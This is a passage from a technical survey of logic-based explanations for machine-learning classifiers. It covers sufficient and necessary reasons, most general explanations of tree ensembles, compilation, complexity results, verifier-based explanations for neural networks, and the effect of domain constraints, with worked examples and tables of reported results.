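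One of their examples grades students. The final score is the larger of the optional project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks run from 0 to 10. A final score of at least 7 earns a B, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. One sufficient reason is "quiz 5 and project 8". The project mark guarantees at least a B, and a quiz mark of 5 limits the average to 8.5, which is too low for an A.

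The inflated version is "quiz from 0 to 6.6, and project from 7 to 8.8". The exact limits are a little wider, allowing any quiz mark below about 6.67 and any project mark of at least 7 and below 9. The procedure moves each limit in steps and stops at the last step that works. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) points out that large steps can overshoot and leave a range too narrow. Its alternative, Onestep, finds each range by solving an optimisation problem instead.

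Inflated explanations are the same as general sufficient reasons when features have finitely many values and the inflation procedure may add any of them. Both start from a minimal set of features and allow as many values as possible. For numeric features, the procedure searches only for an unbroken range, so it cannot produce a condition such as "under 18 or over 65".

The order in which the procedure widens the features can affect the result. For the 42-year-old, widening age first gives "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27", while widening BMI first gives "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25". Only the general reason contains both explanations.

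### The most general explanation

If a user is to see only one explanation, it might as well be the one that applies most widely. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), Izza, Ignatiev, Rubin and colleagues show how to find it for random forests and boosted trees. They measure an explanation $E$ by the share of the input space it covers:

$$\text{size}(E)=\prod_i\frac{|E_i|}{|D_i|},$$

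where $D_i$ is the full range of feature $i$ and $E_i$ is the part that the explanation allows. A feature that the explanation does not mention contributes a factor of 1.

The search uses two solvers. One finds the largest "box" of ranges that contains the instance and has not yet been ruled out. The other searches the box for a counterexample, an input that gets a different decision. If it finds one, all later boxes must exclude it. The first box without a counterexample is the answer, because the search has already ruled out every larger box.

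Suppose that age runs from 0 to 100 and BMI from 10 to 50. For the 42-year-old, the search could go like this:

| Proposed box | Share of inputs | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | Age 30, BMI 20 |
| BMI at least 25 | 62.5% | Age 10, BMI 26 |
| Age at least 40 | 60% | Age 50, BMI 20 |
| BMI at least 27 | 57.5% | Age 10, BMI 28 |
| Age at least 18, BMI at least 25 | 51.3% | Age 30, BMI 26 |
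| Age at least 18, BMI at least 27 | 47.2% | None |

The other general sufficient reason, "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25", covers only 37.5%.

The researchers tested the method on 12 data sets with purely numeric features. For random forests, the largest explanations covered an average of 3.5% to 54% of the input space, depending on the data set. On six of the data sets, this was at least twice the coverage of ordinary inflated explanations. The gain was greatest on a data set about liver disorders, where average coverage rose from 0.39% to 4.2%. On the iris flower data, it rose only from 9.65% to 9.85%. For some individual decisions, the largest explanation covered more than 6,000 times as much as the ordinary one. Results were similar for boosted trees, with average coverage at least doubling on five data sets.

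The better explanations took longer to find. Ordinary inflation took less than a second per forest decision on average, while the search for the largest explanation averaged between 0.14 seconds and about three minutes, depending on the data set. Those times are for an integer programming solver. With a solver for logical constraints, the search on a wine data set hit the 15-minute limit in at least 20 of 25 cases.

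The paper argues that the broadest explanation is most likely to seem sensible to people, but the experiments measured coverage and did not test people's judgments. Coverage is also a crude measure of how widely an explanation applies, since it counts a 95-year-old with a BMI of 50 as heavily as a typical patient. Weighting each range by the share of the training data that falls in it, which the method allows, helps. But the method still multiplies these shares together as if the features were independent, so it may give too much weight to combinations that rarely occur.

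Size and minimality in features can also conflict. The search compares boxes by size alone, without checking whether a smaller set of features would guarantee the decision. Suppose students pass a course if they score at least 99 out of 100 in the exam, or at least 10 in both the exam and the coursework. For a student with 99 in the exam and 50 in the coursework, the exam mark is the only sufficient reason, and the only general sufficient reason is "at least 99 in the exam", which covers 1% of the possible marks. The search would return "at least 10 in both", which covers 81%. Most people would probably find that the better explanation, even though the student did not need the coursework mark to pass.

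## The cost of computing reasons

Each test in the deletion procedure is a search for a counterexample. This search can be done by a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. Solvers for neural networks are called *verifiers*. For a classifier with 30 features, it takes 30 searches to produce one sufficient reason, and another 30 in a different order may produce the same reason again.

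The alternative is to *compile* the classifier, which means translating it into class formulas of a suitable form. A program can then read off the complete or general reason for any decision in time proportional to the size of the formula, and use that reason to list the sufficient and necessary reasons. Compiling usually takes much longer than one round of deletion, but it is done only once per classifier.

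Solvers also work from a logical description of the classifier, but this is usually not a class formula. Ji and Darwiche give the example of a random forest with three trees. The usual encoding adds a variable for each tree to record whether that tree votes for the class, and requires at least two of these variables to be true. Solvers generally need clauses as input, and without extra variables the number of clauses needed to express a majority vote grows exponentially with the number of trees. But the encoding can be false for an instance that belongs to the class if the extra variables have the wrong values, so the operators that produce complete and general reasons can't be applied to it directly.

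### The form that makes reasons easy to read off

Universal literal quantification is the operator used to obtain the complete reason. An applicant satisfies $\forall\ell\cdot\varphi$ if she satisfies $\varphi$ and, if she lacks the characteristic $\ell$, would still satisfy $\varphi$ after acquiring it.

If $\varphi$ is "$\alpha$ and $\beta$", it survives the change exactly when both parts do, so we can apply the operator to each part separately. This can fail for "or". Take the lender's rule $(p\wedge q)\vee(r\wedge\neg q)$ and an unemployed applicant with good credit ($p$) and savings ($r$). She qualifies through the second half, and if she found a job ($q$), she would qualify through the first. The whole rule survives the change, but neither half does, so applying the operator to each half separately would give the wrong result for her.

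Such a switch is possible only if both halves mention $q$. In an *or-decomposable* formula, the parts joined by an "or" never share a feature, so changing one feature affects at most one of them. Darwiche and Ji show that we can then apply the operator to each literal separately, in one pass through the formula. We can apply the operator for the general reason in the same way.

Clauses joined by "and" always have this form, because no clause mentions a feature twice. This is why the shortcut of deleting false literals worked for Greg. The difficulty is that a classifier may need exponentially many clauses. Decision graphs, which are decision trees whose branches can merge again, are often much smaller. Darwiche and Ji give a direct rule for them, provided that a path tests a feature again only to divide the values that earlier tests left open. At each node, two things must hold:

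- The branch that the instance follows guarantees the decision.
- Every other branch either guarantees the decision too or is blocked by the instance's own value.

The earlier tree tests E, F, G and W in that order. At the root, the branch for failing the exam leads to rejection, so Greg needs E to block it. At the next node, his own branch, not-F, leads straight to admission. Either not-F must block the branch for first-time applicants, or that branch must itself guarantee admission, which requires W because Greg's GPA is low. His complete reason is therefore $E\wedge(\neg F\vee W)$.

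### How hard each question is

A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. NP is a class of search problems, many of which have no known efficient algorithm. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

Sufficient reasons are easy to compute for linear models with two classes. Suppose a lender gives 40 points for a steady job, 30 for good credit, 20 for savings and 10 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant with all four has 100 points, so she can lose 40 and still be approved. To test whether a set of her characteristics is sufficient, we subtract the points for everything else and check whether at least 60 remain. To find a shortest sufficient reason, we drop the characteristics worth the fewest points first. We can drop the guarantor and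 savings, which leaves the job and good credit. If we dropped the job first, we would have to keep the other three, which also form a minimal reason, but a longer one.

For a decision tree, testing sufficiency is still easy. We discard the branches that conflict with the fixed characteristics and check whether all the remaining leaves give the same class. One such test per feature finds a minimal reason. But finding a *shortest* one is NP-hard, as Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, review this and later results:

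| Model | Test whether a set is sufficient | Find a minimal sufficient reason | Find a shortest sufficient reason | Find a shortest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | Easy |
| Tree ensemble | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard, with up to one test per feature | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard | NP-hard |

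(The entries for linear models follow from the points argument. The shortest flip removes the characteristics worth the most points first.)

For neural networks, deciding whether a counterexample to sufficiency exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, and so probably harder still. It requires searching over sets of features and checking whether each candidate set guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. The search over sets would probably remain hard even with instant answers to NP questions.

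Simplifying the network helps only in some cases. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks. If each small network reads only one feature, the points argument still works once we know each one's lowest possible output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models whose small networks can read several features at once. For these models, finding a shortest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard even when the number of features per small network has a fixed limit.

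These are worst-case results, and a particular tree or network may be much easier to explain.

### Why flips are easier than guarantees

In the table's decision tree row, a shortest flip is easy to find but a shortest sufficient reason is not. This is because each leaf with a different class gives one clause, made up of the instance's characteristics that block the path to that leaf. Greg's tree has two rejecting leaves. E blocks the first, and either not-F or W blocks the second. The necessary reasons are the clauses that remain after discarding any clause that contains another, so there are never more of them than there are leaves with a different class.

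A shortest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set of these clauses. Finding one is NP-hard, even when all the clauses are written out.

Darwiche and Ji prove a more general version for complete reasons in or-decomposable form. Their algorithm first computes the length of the shortest necessary reason for each part of the formula, as in the calculation of robustness. At each "and", it then discards any part whose shortest necessary reason is longer than another part's. It builds the shortest necessary reasons from the remaining parts by pooling their lists at each "and" and combining one entry from each side at each "or". The two sides of an "or" share no features, so no combination contains another and the algorithm doesn't need to check for redundant ones. The running time is at most proportional to the number of shortest necessary reasons multiplied by the number of connections in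 the formula.

The same approach fails for sufficient reasons because the two sides of an "and" can share features. Each side of $(a\vee b)\wedge(b\vee c)$ needs one characteristic, and adding these gives two, but $b$ alone satisfies both sides. The asymmetry therefore comes partly from the chosen form. Darwiche and Ji note that if the sides of every "and", rather than every "or", shared no features, the shortest sufficient reasons would be the easy ones to list. For the or-decomposable form, they offer an algorithm that tries increasing lengths, starting from 0. It was fairly fast in their tests but has no comparable guarantee.

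### Allowing a small chance of error

Some researchers relax the guarantee, hoping for shorter explanations. They require only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features take random values. This can make the computation harder, because the deletion procedure no longer works.

Suppose all sixteen applicants are equally likely and we want 80% certainty that Greg is admitted. We try his characteristics in the order W, not-F, not-G, E:

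| Dropped | What remains | Chance of admission | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | E, not-F, not-G | 100% | Leave it out |
| not-F | E, not-G | 75% | Put not-F back |
| not-G | E, not-F | 100% | Leave it out |
| E | not-F | 50% | Put E back |

The result is (E, not-F), which is not minimal because E alone gives 87.5%. His earlier application was needed only while his low GPA was also fixed, since a low GPA reduces the chance of admission. This problem cannot arise when a reason must guarantee the decision, because fixing another characteristic never breaks the guarantee.

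A second pass would fix this example, but Bassan and colleagues prove that repeated deletion can also stop before reaching a minimal reason of this kind. They cite an earlier proof that finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

Their own contribution is to treat many kinds of explanation as the single problem of finding a small set of features whose score reaches a threshold. The kinds differ only in how the score is computed. This lets Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears for *global* explanations, which concern the classifier as a whole. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if inputs that agree on those features get the same class with an average probability of at least $\delta$. Fixing another feature may lower the probability for some inputs, as it does for Greg, but it never lowers the average, so deletion works again.

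A minimal global reason can therefore be found in polynomial time for a decision tree with independent features. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, the same is true of any model that makes predictions efficiently, including neural networks. When the features are also independent, a greedy method can find a global set for flipping decisions. This set is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the size of the data set. For a single decision, no efficient method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the data set has only one entry.

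These results show which features a model relies on, but they are averages over everyone, so an applicant who was turned down can learn little from them about why.

### Compiling random forests

Ji and Darwiche build class formulas for random forests with a *sorting network*, a fixed arrangement of steps that each put two inputs in order. If the inputs are votes, with 1 for the class and 0 against, the larger of two votes is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". If the inputs are the trees' class formulas instead, the outputs are formulas too. For example, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class. With eight trees and two classes, that output is the forest's class formula.

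For more than two classes, the method compares the class with each rival in turn. The class gets at least as many votes as a rival exactly when the number of trees that vote for the class plus the number that do not vote for the rival is at least the total number of trees.

This step is fast. On the 19 data sets from the robustness experiments, it never took more than 7.2 seconds to produce the formulas for all classes, and with 1,000 trees the slowest case took about five and a half minutes. But the trees test many of the same features, so the results are not generally or-decomposable. A more expensive version carries out each "and" and "or" on decision graphs that obey the rule about repeated tests. Ji and Darwiche used it to compile forests of 9 to 100 trees, with at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 data sets. Six of these data sets show how widely the cost varies:

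| Data set | Features | Trees | Average time to compile one class | Average sufficient reasons per decision | Average time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 s | 1.0 | 0.0001 s |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 1.1 s | 2.8 | 0.0001 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 s | 3.5 | 0.03 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 s | 40 | 1.3 s |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 512 s | 132 | 7.4 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 s | 761 | 77 s |

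The number of trees in a forest is a poor predictor of how much computation its reasons require. The threeOf9 forest has 2,830 nodes in its 100 trees, but its class formulas need only 39 nodes each because the trees together compute a simple function. The wine forest has only 403 nodes, but its class formulas average 2.6 million. How hard a forest is to compile is also a poor predictor of how long the list of reasons will be, as ann-thyroid shows.

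On 13 of the 19 data sets, the average decision had fewer than seven sufficient reasons, few enough for a person to read, and listing them took less than a twentieth of a second. On the ionosphere data, 761 reasons for one decision are too many for a person to read, so the complete reason is more useful as an input to tests, such as the test for bias.

The trees were at most four tests deep, and trees in practical forests are often much deeper. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solvers can handle forests with more trees. A solver is better for finding one reason for a large forest's decision, while compilation suits an auditor who needs every reason or has many decisions to examine.

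### Compiling Bayesian networks

Zhang and Darwiche compile Bayesian networks by trying feature values one group at a time and stopping as soon as the class is determined. The network's structure helps them detect this early, because the untried features may be connected to the class and the known features only through a few intermediate variables. If some rival class is at least as probable as the target class for every setting of those variables, the untried features can't change that, and the program can skip all their remaining combinations.

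The program builds a formula for the instances outside the target class, in which the sides of each "and" share no features. It then negates this formula, which swaps "and" with "or" and gives an or-decomposable formula for the class itself.

The new method solved 492 of 554 test problems within a limit of four hours per problem, and the best earlier method solved 166. The problems came from five networks of 54 to 223 variables and used 13 to 30 of the variables as features. One of the networks has 22 yes/no features, and so about 4.2 million instances. For one target variable in this network, the new method compiled a class of 1.7 million instances into a formula of 2,453 nodes in 30 seconds, while the earlier method took nearly seven hours.

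For that 22-feature network, the exponent in the bound on the running time averages 27.7, compared with 40 for checking every instance separately. This is a very large saving, but the worst case is still exponential, and 62 of the problems remained unsolved.

### Neural networks: shrinking the network first

Compilation has worked for small networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, such as the digit classifier with the three-pixel reason. For ordinary networks, researchers rely on verifiers. They usually check only inputs close to the original to keep the task manageable, so the guarantee covers only small changes to the remaining pixels.

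Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up the deletion procedure with *abstraction and refinement* in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which gives each class a range that always contains the original network's value. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the range of every other class, the fixed pixels guarantee the decision in the original network too.

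If the ranges overlap, the check on the small network is inconclusive. The procedure then takes a counterexample from the small network and tests it on the original. If the original also changes its decision, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If not, the merging produced the counterexample, so the procedure splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

A toy network with three inputs shows why the second step matters. Fixing only the third input guarantees class 2. Merging three hidden neurons into one gives a range of 17 to 59 for class 2 and 4 to 28 for class 1. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish the guarantee. Splitting one of the neurons off again narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap and so establish the guarantee without the full network.

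If the procedure runs to the end, its explanation is sufficient and minimal for nearby inputs, and is the same one that ordinary deletion would find. The average times per image were as follows:

| Images | Ordinary deletion | With abstraction and refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 208 s | 122 s |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

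Explaining each traffic sign still took almost three hours. Stopping early gives a sufficient explanation that may contain unnecessary pixels. After 100 seconds, the explanations for digits averaged 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

### FAME: freeing many pixels at once

Testing one pixel at a time is slow, but it would be a mistake to test pixels separately and then free all those that pass, because features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together. Greg, for example, can lose his earlier application or his work experience and still be sure of admission, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) can safely free several pixels at once because it bounds their combined effect.

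For each rival class, their method computes a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score could exceed the predicted class's. This makes the problem similar to the lender's points. Each pixel can add at most a certain amount to a rival's score, and a group of pixels can be freed together if their total still keeps every rival's score below the predicted class's. There is a separate limit for each rival, and choosing the largest group is NP-hard when there is more than one. A greedy method that picks the safest pixel each time came within about nine pixels of the best possible group on average, in a single round.

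The bounds are loose when every pixel may vary at once, so FAME first computes them with only a limited number allowed to vary. It then frees a group of pixels, recomputes the bounds with those pixels free, and repeats until it can free no more.

The resulting explanation is sufficient for nearby inputs, but it is minimal only relative to the bounds. It may contain pixels that a more exact verifier would remove. Users who want true minimality can pass the result to VERIX+, a leading exact tool. Boumazouza and colleagues compared the two on four small networks:

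| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138 s |

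On its own, FAME was faster every time. Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations are consistently smaller, but they were not smaller on the fully connected network for traffic signs. On the other three networks, FAME's explanations were smaller on average than the minimal ones from VERIX+. This is possible because a minimal reason need not be short, and the two tools remove features in different orders.

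The fully connected networks have only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The convolutional ones have two layers of four filters, followed by a layer of twenty neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers and over 100,000 weights. The exact tools ran out of time or memory on this network. Running FAME in repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, while a single round freed between five and six.

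The paper gives a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a final check of single pixels. That check can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images. By either average, the explanations kept more than half of the image, and a person would probably learn little from one.

### Large models and transformers

Large language models have many billions of weights, far more than ResNet-2B. Every method that proves sufficiency for general neural networks over continuous inputs depends on verifiers, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* acknowledges that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

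One way to avoid the problem is to explain only part of a network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds minimal sufficient sets of *concepts*, which are neurons inside a vision model, instead of pixels. The layer it explains must be linear and have bounded inputs, which avoids the hardest part of the search. However, the explanation can be hard to interpret because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The paper leaves transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work.

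*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, can exactly compute the attention mechanism of a language model. It then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states. Its formal guarantees apply to a restricted kind of transformer. They concern whether two automata define the same probabilities over texts, so the result is a step towards verification but does not yet provide a way to compute sufficient reasons.

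A decision about text may have no sufficient reason. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, consider explanations that quote part of the input, and call the quoted part sufficient if every text that contains it gets the same class. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole of the first review is not a sufficient explanation. The proof that every decision has a sufficient reason doesn't apply here because it relied on a fixed list of features, which meant that no complete instance could be part of another.

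The same thing happens with molecules when the explanation is a fragment of the molecule's structure. In a data set of chemicals that may cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in another molecule with the opposite label. Weinbauer and colleagues found such conflicts in nine of the ten data sets they examined, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and text sentiment. On those nine, no classifier that matches the labels can have a sufficient explanation of this kind for every decision, however much computing power is available. Treating each position in a fixed-length text as a feature restores the guarantee that every decision has a sufficient explanation, but the explanation must then include a word's position and sometimes the words around it.

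## Which inputs a reason should cover

Methods for neural networks usually check only nearby inputs because checking all of them takes too long. There is also an argument of principle for covering fewer inputs. A sufficient reason guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, including combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) object in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that covering such combinations makes reasons longer than necessary. Covering them also suggests changes that would flip the decision but that nobody could make.

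Suppose Greg's college lets people apply again only if they have passed the exam. This rules out four of the sixteen possible applicants, those with not-E and not-F. Among the remaining twelve, everyone who has applied before gets in, so Greg's reason (E, not-F) shrinks to (not-F). His other reason, (E, W), doesn't change, because a first-time applicant with work experience may still have failed the exam.

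His necessary reasons change too. Failing the exam used to be enough to get him rejected, but a repeat applicant who failed the exam is now impossible, so he would also have to be a first-time applicant. The other change that would get him rejected, being a first-time applicant without work experience, is still possible.

### Building constraints into the definition

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on impossible instances. Let $\kappa$ be a formula true of exactly the possible instances, and $\Delta$ the class formula. The sufficient reasons are then the prime implicants of $\kappa\rightarrow\Delta$ ("if $\kappa$, then $\Delta$") that are true of the instance. For the college, $\kappa$ is "E or not-E-and-F", or more simply $E\vee F$, and

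$$(E\vee F)\rightarrow\big(E\wedge(\neg F\vee G\vee W)\big)\;\equiv\;\neg F\vee(E\wedge G)\vee(E\wedge W).$$

Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a constrained one, so taking constraints into account never makes the shortest reason longer. Counting impossible instances as rejections can make the shortest reason for admission longer, because it must then rule out all of those instances.

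Gorji and Rubin tested the definition on a decision tree that predicts recovery from a head injury. Each age group is a separate yes/no feature, and the constraint is that exactly one is true. For one patient, the ordinary sufficient reason had four conditions, two of which were "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". The constraint allowed a reason with three conditions, in which "in age group 1" replaced those two. The longer reason is still sufficient under the constraint and applies to more patients, since it covers age groups 1 to 5. They see no basis for preferring either reason and report both.

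Since $\kappa\rightarrow\Delta$ is an ordinary formula, we can compute a complete reason from it in the usual way. Gorji and Rubin (2021) had pointed out this possibility in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. Greg's complete reason is $\neg F\vee(E\wedge W)$. It is still the weakest condition built from his characteristics that guarantees admission, but the guarantee now covers only possible applicants. Its prime implicates are his two new necessary reasons. Yu and colleagues prove that sufficient and necessary reasons still determine each other under constraints.

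Among the possible applicants, this formula covers the same people as Greg's original complete reason. Other constraints can make his complete reason cover more people. If every applicant had either a high GPA or work experience, passing the exam would guarantee admission, and Greg's complete reason would be just "E". Susan also satisfies "E", so she and Greg would share that reason.

### Learning the constraints from data

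Someone has to supply the constraints. Yu and colleagues extract them automatically, as if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if a person is someone's husband, then he is married". They then explain decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and small neural networks with two-valued weights. Some of the average sizes of the smallest reasons and smallest flips were as follows:

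| Data set | Model | Smallest reason, before and after | Smallest flip, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | Decision list | 7.46, 3.65 | 1.00, 1.60 |
| adult (income) | Neural network | 7.51, 3.00 | 1.40, 2.15 |
| compas (reoffending) | Boosted trees | 3.91, 3.09 | 1.06, 1.15 |
| lending | Boosted trees | 1.99, 1.80 | 1.00, 2.04 |
| recidivism | Decision list | 9.51, 5.58 | 1.00, 1.23 |

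Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Every flip under constraints contains an ordinary flip, so adding constraints can never make the smallest flip smaller. On the lending data, the smallest flip doubled in size, which suggests that many of the original single-feature changes violated a constraint.

The rules are learned from data, so they may not hold for new cases. On average they held for over 99% of held-out cases, but there were about 2,000 of them per data set. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of new cases, the average new case breaks 20 of them. An explanation guarantees nothing about a case that breaks a rule it relies on. Yu and colleagues can list the rules behind each explanation, so a person can at least check them. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses mined rules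 both to explain tree-based models and to improve their predictions.

### Reasons that have little to do with the classifier

Constraints also make some strange reasons sufficient. Yu and colleagues give a classifier that answers "yes" when at least two of three features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true, and an instance where $a$ and $b$ are true and $c$ is false. If a constraint requires $a$ and $b$ to be true whenever $c$ is false, then "not-$c$" is a sufficient reason for the "yes", even though the falsity of $c$ counts against that answer.

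Gorji and Rubin found something similar in noughts and crosses. They trained a decision tree to recognise boards on which X has won, and gave it one with three Xs in the top row. Once the constraints included the rules about taking turns, one sufficient reason was that three particular squares were empty and a corner held an O, with nothing about the top row.

There can be very many such reasons. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, by Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud, describes a classifier that outputs the value of its last feature, under the constraint that this feature is true exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 features, all of them true, any ten of the first twenty guarantee the decision. This gives 184,756 sufficient reasons made up of features the classifier doesn't use, plus one consisting of the last feature alone.

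Cooper and Amgoud blame the explosion on ignoring dependencies between features. More precisely, it comes from using the constraint to establish that features are sufficient, but not to compare the resulting reasons with each other. Without any constraint, this decision has just one sufficient reason, the last feature. Under the constrained definition, the dependency makes ten other features sufficient.

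To fix this, they compare the *coverage* of reasons, which is the set of possible instances a reason applies to. They discard a reason if another sufficient set of the instance's characteristics covers all the same possible instances and more. In the example, only the last feature remains. In the majority example, they discard "not-$c$" because it covers one possible instance, while "$a$" covers that one and two more. For the head-injury patient, they keep the longer reason and discard the shorter one. They keep both of Greg's reasons because (not-F) and (E, W) each cover someone the other does not.

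The difference matters for bias. Suppose a lender rejects all women, and a pregnant woman applies. Without constraints, her only sufficient reason is "woman", so the decision is biased. Adding the constraint that only women can be pregnant makes "pregnant" a second sufficient reason. That reason doesn't include her sex, so if sex is the only protected feature, the decision passes the usual test for bias. This is formally correct because no possible applicant differs from her only in sex, but it is plainly the wrong answer for an auditor. Comparing coverage removes "pregnant" and leaves "woman".

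As a result, the remaining reasons no longer determine the flips, a drawback that Cooper and Amgoud do not discuss. From "woman" alone, we would conclude that changing her sex is a complete flip, but a possible flip must also change her pregnancy status.

They also don't address whether a weakest condition still exists, but their definition implies that one does. Every discarded reason covers only instances that some surviving reason also covers, so the survivors joined by "or" cover the same possible instances as the constrained complete reason. However, the prime implicants of that complete reason include the discarded reasons, so we have to compare coverage to identify the survivors.

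### What constraints cost

Gorji and Rubin show that finding constrained reasons is essentially no harder than finding ordinary ones, as long as we can efficiently write $\kappa\rightarrow\Delta$ in the same form as the classifier. We often can't do this for a decision tree. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) proves that finding even one minimal reason for a tree's decision, which is easy without constraints, becomes NP-hard under arbitrary constraints.

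It stays easy if a program can quickly check whether a clause follows from the constraints. If the constraints are made of two-literal clauses, like $E\vee F$, none of the eight problems studied there becomes harder. Those problems concern finding one or all of the minimal or shortest reasons and flips. Two-literal constraints are common because they describe how the cut-offs in a decision tree are related. For example, an income of at least 40,000 is also at least 30,000.

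Comparing coverage is computationally harder. Testing whether a sufficient set passes the comparison is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, at the same level of the polynomial hierarchy as finding a shortest reason for a neural network. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define versions that require checking only a sample of instances, such as the training data. An algorithm can find these in polynomial time, even for a classifier whose workings are unknown.

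The sampled versions lose what Cooper and Amgoud call *coherence*, the property that no possible instance satisfies reasons for two different decisions. If a sample of animals contains mice and eagles but no platypus, "feeds its young on milk" may be a reason for "mammal" and "lays eggs" a reason for "not a mammal", even though a platypus does both. Of the eleven kinds of explanation Cooper and Amgoud compare, only one has all seven properties they consider desirable. It is produced by searching all possible instances, comparing coverage, and keeping a single minimal reason from each group with equal coverage.

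### Reasons that hold only near the instance

For neural networks, the usual restriction is a neighbourhood of the input. Boumazouza and colleagues define it for an image $x$ as the set of images in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\Omega(x)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel } i\}.$$

A set of pixels is then sufficient if every image in $\Omega(x)$ that agrees with $x$ on those pixels gets the same class. Membership in $\Omega(x)$ is a logical constraint that changes with each instance, so a single weakest condition exists for the same reason as before, although Boumazouza and colleagues do not construct it.

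The guarantee doesn't cover images further away. The college equivalent would be to consider only applicants who differ from Greg in at most one feature. His only sufficient reason would then be "E", because failing the exam is the only single change that gets him rejected. But the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passed the exam (E) and has neither a high GPA nor work experience. She differs from Greg in two features, so she is outside the neighbourhood. Two instances that share an ordinary sufficient reason always get the same decision, but that doesn't hold for reasons restricted to a neighbourhood.

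The length of such a reason also depends on $\varepsilon$. If no disturbance within the neighbourhood changes the class, the empty set is a sufficient reason. Increasing $\varepsilon$ can only add inputs to rule out, so it never makes the shortest reason shorter. A reason may therefore be short only because $\varepsilon$ is small.

Limiting a reason to slightly altered inputs only partly answers the objection about unrealistic inputs. It excludes most of the absurd ones, because a slightly altered photograph of a traffic sign still looks like a traffic sign. But it also excludes photographs of the same sign in the rain or from another angle, which are the inputs a driver would care about.

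The restriction would also have hidden the weakness in the network that recognised a 0 from three white pixels. The images that fooled it looked like a 1, so they were far from the original 0. They were unrealistic only in that nobody had drawn them, and an attacker could have done so. For safety and security, there is a good case for covering every input the classifier could receive, even if it makes the reasons longer.

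### Probabilistic sufficient reasons

Instead of excluding inputs, we can tolerate some exceptions, as in the relaxed guarantee described earlier. Formally, a set $S$ of characteristics of $x$ is a *$\delta$-sufficient reason* if, for a random instance $z$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{decision}(z)=\text{decision}(x)\;\big|\;z\text{ has every characteristic in }S\big]\ge\delta.$$

When $\delta=1$ and every instance has some chance of occurring, this is ordinary sufficiency. If all sixteen applicants are equally likely, "E" is enough to explain Greg's admission at any $\delta$ up to 7/8, because every applicant who satisfies "E" is admitted except the first-time applicant with no other strengths.

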